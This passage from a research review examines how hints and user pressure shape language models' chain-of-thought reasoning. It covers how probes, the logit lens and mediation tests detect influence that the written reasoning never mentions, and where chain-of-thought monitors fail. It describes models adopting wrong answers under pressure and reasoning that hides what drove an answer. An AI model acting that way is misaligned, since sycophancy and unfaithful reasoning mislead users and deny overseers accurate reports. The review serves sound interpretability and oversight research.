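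The study closest to another timing comparison used questions about images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five kinds of user pressure. All five were answer hints: the user stated the wrong answer flatly, presented it as a belief, expressed great confidence in it, claimed authority, or said that others agreed. The flat statement was the most influential overall. On average, models adopted the wrong answer in 58% of single-turn cases after a flat statement and 45% after a claim of authority. In the medical results for GPT-5.4, by contrast, naming a guideline made the assertion more influential, perhaps because a guideline is more credible than a user's own claim to expertise.

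Islam and colleagues also had language models label the kind of step at which the reasoning first gave way to the user. The kind of step depended more on the questions than on any other single factor. On clock faces, the models usually began by misreporting what the image showed. On questions about racial stereotypes, they usually began by adopting the user's belief, and on pathology images the cases were split between the two. Islam and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because agreement on the labels was low, and the labels don't show where in the trace the step occurred. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the medical comparison on other subjects before attributing the difference in timing to the kind of hint alone.

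## What do the model's internal states show about the hint at each step?

In the small model Qwen3-8B, a classifier can tell from the internal states which option a hint favoured. It can do so just before the reasoning starts and again near its end, but hardly at all halfway through. Mirtaheri and Belkin found this U-shaped pattern in traces that never mention the hint. The rise near the end resembles the late influence that Linzmayer and Elhadad measured for answer hints, but their influence curve shows how far the written text favours the hinted answer, while the U-shaped curve shows only where a classifier can detect the hint. The hint may be detectable without affecting the answer, and it may also affect the answer at points where the classifier misses it.

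### Activations, layers and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36. At every layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds its results to these numbers and passes the sums to the next layer. Attention, one part of each layer, copies information from earlier tokens, including those in the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into probabilities for the next token.

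A probe usually takes the activations at one layer and one token and predicts something about the run, such as which option the hint favoured. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation h by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights that work best on training examples and then test the probe on new questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a non-linear probe, which compares new activations with those of the training examples and learns which differences matter. It usually did better than a linear probe, but not for Llama once the reasoning was complete.

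They tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover school science, everyday knowledge and algebra. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then once for every option, with a hint in favour of that option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer in the model's own earlier turn or a metadata tag. They labelled each hinted trace by comparing the two answers:

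| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

Few responses fell outside these groups. To keep only traces that didn't mention the hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped any containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter when the hint was in the model's earlier turn, so some of those traces may mention it.

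### The U-shaped curve

The U-shaped curve comes from a task that Mirtaheri and Belkin call hint recovery, in which the probe predicts which option was hinted. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the trace, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle and rose to 0.95 near the end. Other middle layers gave a similar curve. They present it as an illustration, and it covers one model, one dataset (MMLU) and one hint type (the expert's suggestion). It isn't known whether the other models and hints produce the same shape.

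The high accuracy at the start is unsurprising, because the model has just read the hint. The return to high accuracy at the end is more interesting, and the evidence for it is broader. At the last token of the reasoning, accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, and lower but still well above chance for Llama.

A late signal could simply reflect the answer that the model has chosen. In motivated and aligned traces, the chosen answer is the hinted option, so a probe that could read only the model's choice would still name the hint correctly. It would be wrong on every resistant trace, though, and this limits how well it could do. On a question with four options, each option is the hinted one once, so about a quarter of the hinted prompts favour the answer that the model would give anyway. If the model resists a share r of the other hints, then

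accuracy from the chosen answer alone = 1 − 0.75 × r

To reach 0.95 this way, the model could resist no more than about 7% of the hints that contradict it, but the models resisted the expert's suggestion in a sizable share of cases. Excluding the traces that mention the hint changes these shares somewhat, but Mirtaheri and Belkin also report directly that recovery stayed high when the final answer didn't follow the hint. The late signal therefore contains information about the hint itself.

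The same finding makes the late signal weaker evidence of influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer. They may be right, but if the hint is also readable when the model rejects it, finding it near the end doesn't show that it changed the answer. The model could be comparing its own conclusion with the expert's and keeping its own.

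### Does the hint disappear in the middle?

The model still has access to the hint during the dip in the middle, because the hint is in the prompt and attention can copy it from there at any later token. A model could work through the question for several paragraphs without any trace of the hint in its current activations, then retrieve it when it starts to compare the options.

The dip may also come partly from how the probe works. At the start and end of the reasoning, all traces are at a similar kind of token. Halfway through, one trace may be at a comma and another in the middle of a chemical name. If the model represents the hint only at certain tokens, a probe that takes one token from each trace will usually miss it.

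*Reasoning Theater* shows that a linear probe that uses one token at a time can miss an answer that is readable from many tokens together. The paper tested how well probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from points throughout its reasoning on MMLU questions without hints. The linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, barely better than the 28.24% from a control trained on random labels. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token written so far, was right 87.98% of the time. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes are non-linear, so they may miss less than the linear probe did, but they also use one token at a time.

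The mid-trace accuracy of about 0.25 is also odd because many of these traces end in the hinted answer, so a probe that could detect which option the model currently favoured would identify the hinted option more often than chance. Either the model had no preference yet, or the probe missed both the hint and the preference. An attention probe trained on the same hinted traces could distinguish these possibilities.

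### Hint words in the activations

The logit lens, which Li and colleagues used to track commitment, can also look for the hint at every token without training a probe. It applies the model's own final steps to activations from an intermediate layer:

word scores = U · LayerNorm(z)

Here z is the set of activations, LayerNorm rescales them and U is the matrix that scores each token in the vocabulary. Zaman and Srivastava applied this to the output of attention, which is the information a layer has just copied from other tokens. In traces that never contain words from the hint, such as "Stanford" or "professor", they searched for positions where one of these words was among the five highest-scoring tokens at any layer.

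The hint words often appeared in the model's internal states near the word "answer", both where the model stated its answer in the reasoning and in the prompt for the final answer. They also appeared at contrasts such as "however" and at summarizing phrases such as "considering these". More surprisingly, they appeared at the start of reasoning steps, particularly around step numbers. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the hint may shape the explanation's structure from early on.

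If so, the hint is active at scattered points along the trace, including the middle, where the recovery curve is near chance. Both results could hold if the model retrieves the hint at particular words, because a probe at the halfway token would seldom fall on one of those words. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models, and Zaman and Srivastava searched for words that identify the hint's source, while Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to recover the option it favoured.

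The patterns also vary between models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores of the hint words usually peaked twice between layers 20 and 25. Some other models had a single peak, and gemma-3-4b-it showed none of the patterns on two of the three datasets when the hint was in metadata.

Another problem is that the search starts from positions where a hint word has already appeared. With 28 layers and five words per layer, each position in the 3B model has 140 chances to match a hint word. To show that hint words are especially likely to appear at "however", researchers would need to know how often "however" occurs without them, and how often the same words appear when the prompt contains no hint. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which applies the lens to meaningless filler tokens, subtracts activations across examples to remove noise from formatting. A similar subtraction between hinted and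 unhinted prompts would make the findings on hints easier to trust.

Even a clean match would show only that the hint was present. Zaman and Srivastava say the lens gives a coarse view and cannot establish what caused the answer. They used a separate mediation analysis to investigate the cause.

### Can a probe predict the outcome before the reasoning starts?

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether its response would be motivated. The probes had an AUC of 65 to 82%, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen aligned or resistant one. Guessing would give 50%.

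This is a moderate signal, and it may not reflect a decision to follow the hint. Each question appeared with a hint for every option, and a hint for the model's second choice probably works more often than a hint for an absurd option. A probe could therefore predict the outcome fairly well by detecting how unsure the model was and how plausible it found the hinted option.

Duszenko reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy. Duszenko trained separate linear probes at the last token of the prompt and at each of the 30 tokens leading up to the end of a sycophantic anchor. A sycophantic anchor is a sentence after which the model becomes much less likely to answer correctly. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing again gives 50%. The last column gives the prompt's share of the final improvement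 over chance.

| Model | End of the prompt | End of the anchor | Share present at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 55% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 68% |

Duszenko describes the values at the end of the prompt as close to chance. That is fair for the Llama model, but in the other three, more than half of the eventual signal was present before the reasoning began. The two studies' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest, although the other paper calls such a signal predictive. If the probe's scores for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 65 to 82% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61 to 74%, which overlaps with Duszenko's range of 55 to 68%.

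### An early signal and a developing commitment

An early signal can be moderately predictive even if the model's commitment develops during its reasoning. Suppose the model follows the user's suggestion 70% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. A perfect probe at the end of the prompt could distinguish the two kinds of question but couldn't predict with certainty how a particular run would turn out, so its AUC and balanced accuracy would both be 70%. The prompt would determine how likely the model was to follow the suggestion, and the sentences it happened to write would determine whether it did.

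This explanation fits Duszenko's experiment, which sampled at a temperature of 0.6. But Mirtaheri and Belkin used temperature zero, where the prompt determines the whole trace apart from small numerical variation, so chance in the sampling cannot explain why their AUC stayed below 100%. A more likely reason is that the outcome depends on reasoning the model hasn't done by the end of the prompt, so it may not be readable from the activations there, even though the prompt determines it.

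The accuracy of Duszenko's probes rose across the 30 tokens, and five to eight times faster over the last five than over the first five. Duszenko interprets this as a point where the commitment solidifies. But the last tokens before the end of an anchor are part of the anchor itself. If the model is writing that it will go along with the user, a probe at those tokens may be detecting the meaning of the sentence in progress.

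A classifier that counts words tests this possibility, because it has no access to the activations. Duszenko compared it with the probe on anchors that change accuracy by at least 20 points. The probe did much better for the Llama model (91.9% against 76.7%) and slightly better for Qwen-1.5B. The two did equally well for Qwen-7B, and the word counts did better for Falcon (75.9% against 67.2%). On anchors that change accuracy by at least 50 points, the probe did better by 5.1 points for Qwen-7B and 3.1 for Qwen-1.5B. So the activations sometimes contain information that the word counts miss, but the size of the probe's advantage depends heavily on the model. All these figures rely on the anchor labels, which are uncertain because there are implausibly many of them.

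Falcon combines ordinary attention layers with layers that carry information forward in a separate memory. Duszenko suggests that the signal sits in this memory, which the probes didn't read. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, but a probe can miss information in parts of the model it doesn't read.

### Probes after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on the model's internal states at the end of its reasoning to distinguish traces where it gave the hinted answer because of the hint (motivated) from those where it would have given that answer anyway (aligned). They compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small language model that was given the prompt, the full trace and the answer. The probes did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat better for Llama. Even probes that used internal states from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

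They conclude that internal states are a more reliable guide than the text. But the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same model answering the same kind of question. GPT-5-nano had only instructions, so it couldn't learn which questions the model usually gets right. That information matters a great deal for guessing what the model would have answered without the hint.

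In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) included text classifiers that also learned from labelled examples. They gave two instruction-tuned models maths problems and, when a model got one wrong, asked again with a hint for the correct answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with traces in which it solved a problem on its own. They removed the hint from the prompt before recording the activations, so the probe couldn't detect the hint's words.

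| Information available to the classifier | AUC for Llama-3.1-8B | AUC for Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Surface features of the trace | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| A learned encoding of the text | 0.611 | 0.751 |
| Activations after the whole trace | 0.752 | 0.835 |

The probes on the whole trace beat the best alternative by 0.08 to 0.11, so much of the signal was available without them, some of it from the question alone. This is partly because the hinted traces come from problems the model had failed and the others from problems it had solved, which means a classifier can do fairly well by recognising hard problems.

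With the hint removed, the activations depend only on the question and the written trace, so whatever the probe detected must be in the text in some form, though the simpler text classifiers missed part of it. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the hint was still in the prompt, so their probes could use information from both the trace and the hint.

The labels in such experiments are also less certain than they look. When Angdembay and colleagues reran the failed problems once without a hint, the models solved 59% of them. A switch to the correct answer may therefore have nothing to do with the hint. They treat the label as a description of two sampled answers, not as proof that the model needed the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels also come from one run per prompt, although running at temperature zero removes most of the random variation.

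### Easy questions and hard ones

Without hints, probes can read a model's answer earlier on easier questions. *Reasoning Theater* applied attention probes to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both much larger than the models in the hint experiments. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could often predict the final answer at the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually.

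Gemini 2.5 Flash also read the unfinished traces and predicted which answer the model would give. For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, Gemini's accuracy and the probe's rose at almost the same rate, with an average difference in slope of 0.012. On MMLU the difference was 0.417, because the probe was accurate from early on, while Gemini became accurate only once the text revealed the answer. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU. The paper calls reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident in its answer from start to finish.

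If the same holds with hints, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be little help in determining when the hint took effect on an easy question. The hint could change the model's preferred answer while the model reads the prompt, and the change might not appear in the text until much later. On a hard question, the model forms its answer during the reasoning, so a hint has more opportunity to affect intermediate steps.

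Model size also matters. On MMLU, probe accuracy for the 7B, 14B and 32B distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 stayed fairly flat for much of the trace, then rose late. Macar and colleagues, and Linzmayer and Elhadad, used the 14B version for their transplants. Its late rise without any hint strengthens the objection that the late influence of answer hints on medical questions may just reflect the model's usual timing. This evidence is indirect, because the questions weren't medical and most of the 14B model's layers gave poor probes, possibly because probe training was unstable.

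Traces in which the probe was confident throughout also contained less backtracking. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they averaged 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and corrections per step, against 0.045 in other traces. If a hint makes the model more confident from the start, that could explain Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint makes the word "Wait" 30% rarer. Probing hinted and unhinted traces of the same questions would test this.

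The paper had less success matching individual changes of mind in the text to shifts in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written changes of mind were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b the written change tended to come before the shift. So researchers can't assume that a written change of mind always reports an earlier internal change.

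### Readable information may not be used

A probe finds a statistical association between activations and a label. To learn whether the answer depends on that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports such an experiment on yes-or-no questions without hints. In five instruction-tuned models, linear probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

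Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in random directions. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. So the probe's direction could affect both the answer and the reasoning in these models. However, they also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the final choice directly.

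The result was different in the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Probes predicted its answer with some success, but steering rarely changed the answer. The model may have had the information without relying on it, or its longer reasoning may have corrected for the steering. They also acknowledge that their steering method may be too weak for reasoning models.

Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features behind their probes help cause motivated reasoning. Researchers could test this with steering by removing the direction that identifies the hinted option from the first, middle or last third of a silent trace, one third at a time, and letting the model continue each time. If the hint mattered in the middle despite the dip in the recovery curve, removing the direction there should make the hinted answer less common. A null result would be harder to interpret, because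 the model could still retrieve the hint from the prompt once the steering stopped.

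## Is the influence carried by the written reasoning or by internal states?

A hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning, the model's internal states or both, and the balance depends on the hint and the model. In experiments by Zaman and Srivastava, a hint that gave the answer in metadata mostly affected the model's choice directly, while black squares beside an option mostly affected it through the written reasoning. The step-by-step evidence that written reasoning carries the influence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and distilled models of this kind seem to depend on their written reasoning much more than other models do.

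### Two explanations

According to the sampling-level explanation, the hint changes which sentences the model writes, and those sentences then change the answer. Once the model has written them, the hint is no longer needed, so the model would still be more likely to answer (B) if the professor's remark were deleted from the prompt. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives an explanation of this kind.

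According to the representational explanation, the hint changes the answer through internal states, regardless of what the written reasoning contains. The model might develop a bias toward (B) while reading the prompt and keep it in its activations, or attention might retrieve the hint again when the model picks an option. In either case, the hint would still make the model more likely to answer (B) if a researcher replaced the whole trace with one written without the hint.

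Both explanations can be true of the same trace. The sampling-level explanation also depends on internal states, because they set the probability of every sentence. The professor's remark can make a false claim about the Hohokam more likely only by changing the activations at the tokens where the model begins to write it. The disagreement is about whether internal states affect the answer only by changing the text, or also directly.

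The written reasoning and the answer may also share internal causes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled features, which are patterns of activation that represent particular concepts. Features that were active both when a model answered immediately and when it reasoned first had similarly large effects in the two cases. Features active only during reasoning added nothing. The experiment didn't involve hints, but a hint that acted on such shared features would bias both the reasoning and the final choice.

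### Direct and text-carried effects

Researchers can separate the two routes by varying the prompt and the written reasoning independently, which takes four conditions. The rates below at which the model gives the hinted answer are invented.

| | Clean text | Hinted text |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 10% | 55% |
| Hint in the prompt | 25% | 80% |

Clean text here means ordinary traces written without the hint, whichever answer they reach. (Matched clean traces, by contrast, all reach the hinted answer.) The total effect is 80 − 10 = 70 points, which divides as follows:

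text-carried effect = 55 − 10 = 45 points

direct effect = 25 − 10 = 15 points

interaction = 70 − 45 − 15 = 10 points

The interaction is the effect of combining the hint and the hinted text beyond the sum of their separate effects, and it belongs to neither route. If researchers measure the direct effect with the hinted text in place, they get 80 − 55 = 25 points instead of 15. Both numbers are correct, so a study that reports a direct effect needs to state which text it used.

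In this example, the interaction comes almost entirely from the use of percentages. The hinted text raises the odds of the hinted answer from 1 to 9 to 11 to 9, which multiplies them by 11. The hint multiplies them by 3. If the two simply combined, the result would be

1/9 × 11 × 3 ≈ 3.7, which is a 79% chance

This is only one percentage point below the 80% in the table, so a ten-point interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the hint changed how the model read its own reasoning.

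A large negative interaction would be more informative. Suppose the four rates were 10%, 80%, 80% and 85%. The text-carried and direct effects would both be 70 points, although the total effect is only 75. Either route alone would produce nearly the full effect, so asking which one produced the answer would have no clear meaning. A transplant on such a question would show a strong text-carried effect but would not show that the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway.

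### Where the text ends

The division also depends on where researchers draw the line between the reasoning and the answer. Most complete traces end by stating an answer, which the model then usually repeats. On 28 of the questions that Macar and colleagues used, the unhinted model gave the hinted answer 99% of the time when given the whole transplanted trace, so a direct effect of the hint could add at most one percentage point.

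A model might reason without bias for a page, then write "So the answer is (B)" because of an internal preference for (B). A comparison of complete traces would attribute the whole effect to the text, because the last sentence is part of the text. A large text-carried effect can therefore appear even when the reasoning before the final line had no influence on the answer.

Cutting the trace before the first sentence that states an answer would remove this problem. Researchers could also cut it at many points and let the model continue from each one with and without the hint in the prompt. The gap between the two rates of hinted answers would show how much the hint can still add after that point. If the hint biases many successive sentences, the gap should narrow gradually. If it acts only at the end, the gap should stay wide until the last few sentences. Neither transplant study ran both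 kinds of continuation on the same traces.

### Mediation results by hint type

Zaman and Srivastava measured direct and text-carried effects for complete traces that don't mention the hint. They used three small instruction-tuned models on two sets of school science questions and on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B. They took the probability of the hinted option directly from the model's output instead of counting sampled answers.

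With the professor hint, the text-carried effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. For gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was significantly larger than the text-carried effect on both sets of science questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the text-carried effect was larger on StrategyQA and one science set, but this comparison may rest on few traces because the model often wrote empty or broken reasoning when it received a hint. A related test on these two datasets had only 16 and 24 usable traces.

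The other hints gave a clearer contrast. Direct effects were mostly larger than text-carried effects for metadata hints and generally smaller for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model only has to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough that the model uses its reasoning to reach a decision.

Another of their tests supports this ordering. They replaced each complete trace with three dots, left the hint in the prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the hint was enough to produce it without the trace. The table shows how often the answer changed for the two larger models.

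| Hint | Qwen-3-32B, science | Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | Llama-3.3-70B, science | Llama-3.3-70B, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 25% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Professor | 56% | 12% | 13% | 3% |
| Black squares | 72% | 47% | 50% | 34% |

The ordering is the same in all four columns, although the 50% figure comes from only six traces. For Llama-3.3-70B with metadata, removing the reasoning changed one answer out of 659. This doesn't show that the reasoning played no part in the original runs, because the reasoning alone might also have been enough to produce the same answers without the hint.

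Some of the black-square result could be chance. On the easier science set, the small models switched to the hinted answer on only 3 to 4% of questions with this hint. Chua and Evans found that 1 to 5% of answers change for no interesting reason, though only some of those changes would be to the hinted option. When a trace goes wrong by chance, its text carries the whole effect and the direct effect is zero. A few such cases in a small sample would make the hint appear to work through the text.

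### A negative text-carried effect

For metadata hints, Qwen-3-32B's text-carried effect was unexpectedly negative on both datasets tested. When the hint was removed from the prompt, traces the model had written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than traces it had written without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may suppress implicit hints in models of this type.

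The model might argue for its usual answer and then give the one in the metadata. In the three-dot test on StrategyQA, removing the text never changed the answer in 160 traces, which is consistent with this explanation. On the science questions, removing the text changed the answer a quarter of the time, so the text must have mattered in some of those cases. Reading the traces would show whether the model argues against the answers it then gives.

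If internal states alone carry the hint's influence, transplant resampling would miss it completely, because the method can detect only influence that reaches the text. The curve would stay flat or fall even though the hint had changed the answer.

### How silent were the traces?

These text-carried effects are meaningful only if the traces really did not acknowledge that the hint had influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b to judge this and compared its judgments with their own labels on 100 traces. Only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the influence actually did (precision), and it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements (recall).

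These errors affect the results less than the figures suggest. Together with the judge's overall accuracy of 80%, the figures imply that it classed 86 of the 100 traces as not acknowledging the hint, and that 11 of those, roughly one in eight, did acknowledge it. A judge based on GPT-4o wrongly classed far fewer traces as acknowledging the hint but missed about as many that did.

Zaman and Srivastava also repeated two of their tests with a stricter filter that kept only traces containing no words from the hint. One was the test with three dots. The other trains the model to forget a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes when it doesn't reason. The results held, apart from small decreases. Zaman and Srivastava don't report rerunning the mediation analysis, but it may already have used this filter. They left Qwen-3-32B out of the professor analysis on the science questions because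 all of its traces contained words from the hint, although the judge had classed 55 of them as not acknowledging it.

They also found that the hinted text often lowered the probability of the other options, and they take this as evidence that silent reasoning can work by ruling out alternatives. This inference needs some care, because if the model put probability only on the listed options, any loss for the others would equal the gain for the hinted one. The two measurements can differ only because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't options. It is plausible that hinted reasoning skips arguments for other answers, but the wording of the traces is better evidence for this than these probabilities are.

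### Tests that could separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions in several experiments. The table describes what each would predict if it were the only one at work.

| Test | If only the text carries the influence | If internal states bypass the text | Run on hinted traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted text without the hint | The hinted answer stays common | The rate falls to its baseline | Yes, step by step |
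| Clean text with the hint | The rate stays near its baseline | The hinted answer becomes common | Yes, for complete traces |
| Probing identical text with and without the hint | The states favour the same answer in both cases | The states favour the hinted answer only with the hint | Only without the hint |
| Blocking attention to the hint during chosen steps | Blocking matters while the model writes, but not when it answers | Blocking matters when the model answers, even if the text stays the same | Apparently not |
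| Patching in activations from an unhinted run, with the text fixed | The answer stays the same | The hinted answer becomes less common | No clear case |

Transplants have provided the most evidence that the written reasoning carries the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds a simpler demonstration, in which researchers inserted a made-up thought into a model's reasoning. One such thought was that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The outputs changed, and the inserted text must have caused this because nothing in the prompt favoured the change. The models seldom acknowledged the text's influence. However, an explicit instruction is much easier to follow than a slightly biased argument, so the result reveals little about how strong silent nudges are.

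Placing clean text after the hint can make an indirect effect look direct. In the medical study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, the models mentioned the hint in most of their traces, so a long trace that ignores it is unusual on that prompt. If the model continues reasoning from there, it may mention the hint in its next sentence, and the effect would count as direct even though it passes through newly written text. Forcing an immediate answer prevents this but also removes the model's chance to reconsider. The nearest step-by-step evidence is the reverse experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad, where a residual rate of 28% suggests a direct route for answer hints. However, the model had written the text used there with the hint in its prompt, so the text wasn't clean.

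Angdembay and colleagues did half of the probing test by recording the activations after removing the hint. They did not record the activations for the same words with the hint still in place. The two sets of activations would almost certainly differ, because attention can reach the hint when it is present. The difference matters only if it changes the answer, and testing that would require an intervention after the probe.

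### Blocking attention and patching states

Nobody appears to have blocked attention to a hint during chosen steps of a silent trace. In principle, this only requires zeroing the attention from the tokens in those steps to the hint's tokens and leaving everything else unchanged. Blocking it during the middle third of the reasoning, for example, would show whether the model needs the hint there.

The hint can also affect the model indirectly, because every token after the hint may have copied information from it, and later tokens can use those copies. If the professor's remark comes before the question, the whole question may contain such copies. The medical hints are the last sentence of the prompt, after the answer options, which leaves fewer places for copies and makes those prompts better suited to this test. Copies in the reasoning would remain unless the researcher also blocked the hint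 during all the earlier steps.

A hint could still be influencing the model even if blocking has only a small effect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used the technique on Qwen3-235B, which multiplies more accurately when meaningless filler tokens come before its answer. Blocking the final stretch of filler from all the preceding context changed accuracy by at most 1 to 2%. The paper concludes that the benefit is spread over many routes. If a hint's influence is spread out in the same way, blocking one route may change little.

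Experiments on dialogues have come closer to finding the parts of a model that respond to a user's opinion. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined attention heads, the units within each layer that copy information between tokens. In Gemma-3, the heads most closely linked to sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, focusing on the user's disagreement and on the model's own expressions of agreement, such as an apology. Steering these heads reduced sycophantic answers. But they seem to react to both the user's pressure and the text the model wrote in response, so steering them would reduce both effects without showing how much each contributed.

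The relevant heads also depend on the kind of pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies heads that carry the answer a user believes in. When the user only asks whether the model is sure, a largely different set of heads is involved. Several heads in this second set encode the model's original correct answer, possibly to suppress it. Answer hints and evidence hints may also involve different heads, so researchers shouldn't assume that heads found with a professor hint also carry a false clinical claim.

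Researchers have used patching to study reasoning for some time, but mostly without hints. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied activations from runs with reasoning into runs without it, on simple maths word problems. The patched model behaved more as if it had reasoned. Activations from the same question worked best, but those from a different question also helped, so part of what a patch transfers can be a general way of answering rather than information about the question. A hint experiment would need a similar control that patches in activations from an unhinted run on another question.

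*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the one in the table. It compares holding only a trace's words fixed with holding its internal states fixed as well. Any difference between the two comes from information in the states that the words don't determine. The paper also includes hinted multiple-choice questions, and its judge sorts traces into those that never mention the hint, those that mention it without relying on it, and those that use it as a reason. The same comparison could therefore be run on only the traces that never mention the hint.

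These interventions may also change the process they are meant to measure. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, changed digits in gpt-oss-20b's written additions of three-digit numbers. On average, the next output followed the changed digit only 39.3% of the time. When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of 60 hand-labelled continuations.

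Kang and colleagues then made the same kind of change to the internal states at one step. Changes in the middle layers usually altered the output, but after changes in earlier or later layers the model mostly kept its original result. Forcing the model to use attention patterns from undisturbed runs made it follow the changed digits more often. They conclude that the model can detect an altered number and shift its attention elsewhere, so altering the text makes it look less important than it is.

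Silent hinted traces should cause less trouble, because they rarely contain an error as obvious as a wrong digit. But if a researcher combines hinted text with activations from an unhinted run, the two may conflict, and the answer could change because of that conflict instead of the missing hint. Patching in activations from another hinted run would help measure this effect, since any change it caused couldn't be due to removing the hint.

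### How can the text drift while the probe finds nothing?

The influence curves from Macar and colleagues rise steadily through the middle of the trace, where Mirtaheri and Belkin could barely detect the hinted option in the model's activations. The results come from different models, so they may not conflict. If the same model showed both, they could be reconciled in two main ways.

The hint may no longer act by the middle of the chain of thought. Suppose it makes the model write a false claim in the third sentence, which raises the chance of (B) from 10% to 40%, and the model then reasons exactly as it would without the hint. The published curves would still climb from 40% towards 100%, because they include only traces that end in (B). A probe would not find the hint after the third sentence.

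The other possibility is that the hint acts throughout, but only at a few tokens, such as those that begin a sentence. Suppose a probe could identify the hinted option perfectly at one token in twenty and had to guess among four options at the rest. Its accuracy would be

0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 25% ≈ 29%

This would be hard to tell from chance, even though the hint influenced every sentence. Zaman and Srivastava found hint words at the start of reasoning steps, which fits this possibility better.

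Averaging the influence curves of all hinted traces, including those that reject the hint, would distinguish the two explanations. As the step-by-step derivation showed, this average can rise at a given point only if the hint changes the probabilities of the sentences there, which the hint can do only through internal states. A rise in the middle would therefore mean that the hint was active there and the probe missed it. If the average stayed flat there, the steady climb in the published curves would come from how the traces were selected.

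Traces that mention the hint are a problem for this average, so a useful separate check would be to block attention to the hint in the middle third of the trace. If the hint acts at scattered tokens, this should make the hinted answer less common, unless the model can read enough from earlier copies of the hint.

The signal's return near the end of a trace could reflect a direct effect of the hint, which a transplant cannot detect because it removes the hint. The text might increasingly favour (B) through the middle of the trace, and the professor's remark might then directly influence the model again as it chooses. The probe's high accuracy at the end is compatible with this but doesn't establish it.

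### Distilled models depend more on their text

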